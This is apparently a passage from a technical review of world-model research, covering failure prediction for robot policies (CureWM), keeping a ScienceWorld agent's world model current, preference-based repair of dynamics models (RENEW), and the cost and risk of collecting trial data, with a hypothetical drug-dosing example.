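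Altered demonstrations also produced failures at a higher rate, 30% compared with 3% for the policy, which failed in only 238 of 8,000 attempts. Most of those 238 failures came from two tasks. But the test favoured altered demonstrations, because its failures came from the same kinds of alteration. When the researchers left out one kind at a time during training, the model improved on some of the omitted kinds but got worse on tilted wrists in one of two sets. Xu and colleagues don't conclude that policy failures are useless, and World-VLA-Loop, described earlier, used such failures to help improve robot policies.

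On LIBERO-10, another set of tasks, CureWM made almost no difference. The model already predicted failure for nearly every attempt, including 99% of the successful ones, so it made few false predictions of success but was no better than chance at telling success from failure.

For a real robot arm moving a cup, the number of failures that looked like successes fell from 27 to 10 out of 30 by an automatic measure. People who judged some of the same videos counted fewer successes but agreed that the predictions had improved.

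Better predictions did not lead to better control. The world model on LIBERO also chooses the robot's actions, and its average success rate was 96.6% after CureWM and 96.8% after ordinary further training. On two simulated household tasks, success initially fell from 28 to 17 out of 30 for opening a drawer and from 30 to 23 out of 30 for closing a double door, probably partly because the model had also learned to imitate the failed actions. When Xu and colleagues turned off that part of the training, success rose to 20 for the drawer and 30 for the door, but the gap between predicted values halved.

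### A world model that keeps up with its policy

New data can go out of date as a policy improves and reaches situations that earlier policies did not. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a language-model agent in ScienceWorld, a text game of elementary science tasks. The agent considers several actions, a world model predicts the game's response to each, and a value network estimates the chance of success from there. Training shifts the policy towards the most promising action.

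In one run, the researchers never updated the initial world model. In three others, they updated it after every round with the agent's latest play.

| Measure in ScienceWorld | Updated world model | Fixed world model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies predicted exactly, first quarter of training | 84% | 81% |
| Replies predicted exactly, last quarter | 85% | 68% |
| Endings of episodes foreseen, last quarter | 75% | 49% |
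| Final success rate | 47.2% | 38.7% |

An agent trained without a world model reached 39.3%, so the fixed model did not help. This may be partly because the fixed model missed about half of all episode endings. In many tasks the agent has to commit to an answer by focusing on an object, and a wrong choice ends the episode, but the fixed model could predict that the episode would continue. In multi-step tasks, the agent with the fixed model ended 63% of its training episodes with a wrong choice, both at the start and at the end of training. With the updated model, this share fell from 66% to about a third.

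Gao and colleagues also regularly checked the predictions in the real game by replaying an episode up to some step, trying a different action and comparing the final results. In the last quarter of training, when two actions led to different results and the predicted difference between them was large, the updated model's preference was right in 93% of cases and the fixed model's in 64%. The method gives less weight to preferences that fail this check, which probably limited the harm.

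The evidence for the fixed model comes from a single run, and each model was tested on the situations its own policy reached, so the models weren't tested on the same situations. In ALFWorld, a simpler text game about household tasks, the fixed model was still useful. The success rate was 63.5% without a model, 76.3% with the fixed model and 88.4% with the updated one. These results fit the Atari experiments, in which frozen reward models failed in some games but not in others.

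### Asking which prediction looks real

RENEW, the method of Bhamidipaty and colleagues, is meant to repair a dynamics model without running new actions. A judge sees two imagined steps and picks the more realistic one. The model is then trained on these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the log-probability it gives each step instead of a reward. If the judge rejects a step through a wall, training makes that step less likely. Most of the comparisons come from situations where several versions of the model make different predictions.

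On mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted steps from 87.6% to 97.2%. Asking about random situations raised it to only 93.2%. But comparisons carry much less information than recorded steps. A model learning the dynamics from scratch needed about a million comparisons to do as well as with 1,000 recorded steps.

The judge in these experiments was a program with access to the true dynamics. People might do as well with walls, since everyone knows that walls are solid, and this knowledge would add evidence that the stored dataset lacks. Human judgment would help little with drug doses, because few people could say which of two imagined blood-pressure readings is more realistic. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors and uncertainty, so it remains to be shown that the repaired models lead to better plans.

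### When a trial costs too much

Most of these experiments ran untried actions in a simulator, where a failure wastes only computing time. On the real arm, Xu and colleagues had to run 140 altered cup demonstrations, and 107 of them failed, which is acceptable with a cup. Other data is harder to collect. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give driving data from near-accidents as an example of data too dangerous to collect on purpose, and Kim and colleagues note that cost or ethics may make it almost impossible to gather enough data on every action.

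CURE's formula for missing clips has no term for harm. For the 1,000 very sick patients in the hospital example, with four options and a cap of 10, it would require at least 25 patients per option. The low dose has 20 records, so it would need 5 more. If its true survival rate is 74%, compared with 78% on the medium dose, giving those 5 patients the low dose instead of the medium dose would cause 0.2 more deaths on average. Withholding the drug has no records, so it would need 25 patients. If the survival rate without the drug is 45%, about 8 more of them would die than on the medium dose.

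A trial of an action is worth considering only if the action's highest plausible survival rate is above 78%, the rate for the best action already covered. Doctors who know why the drug is necessary can probably rule out that withholding it would save more patients, although they couldn't do so from the records alone. They can't rule out that the low dose would save more, and a careful trial could settle that question at a much lower risk than a trial of withholding the drug.
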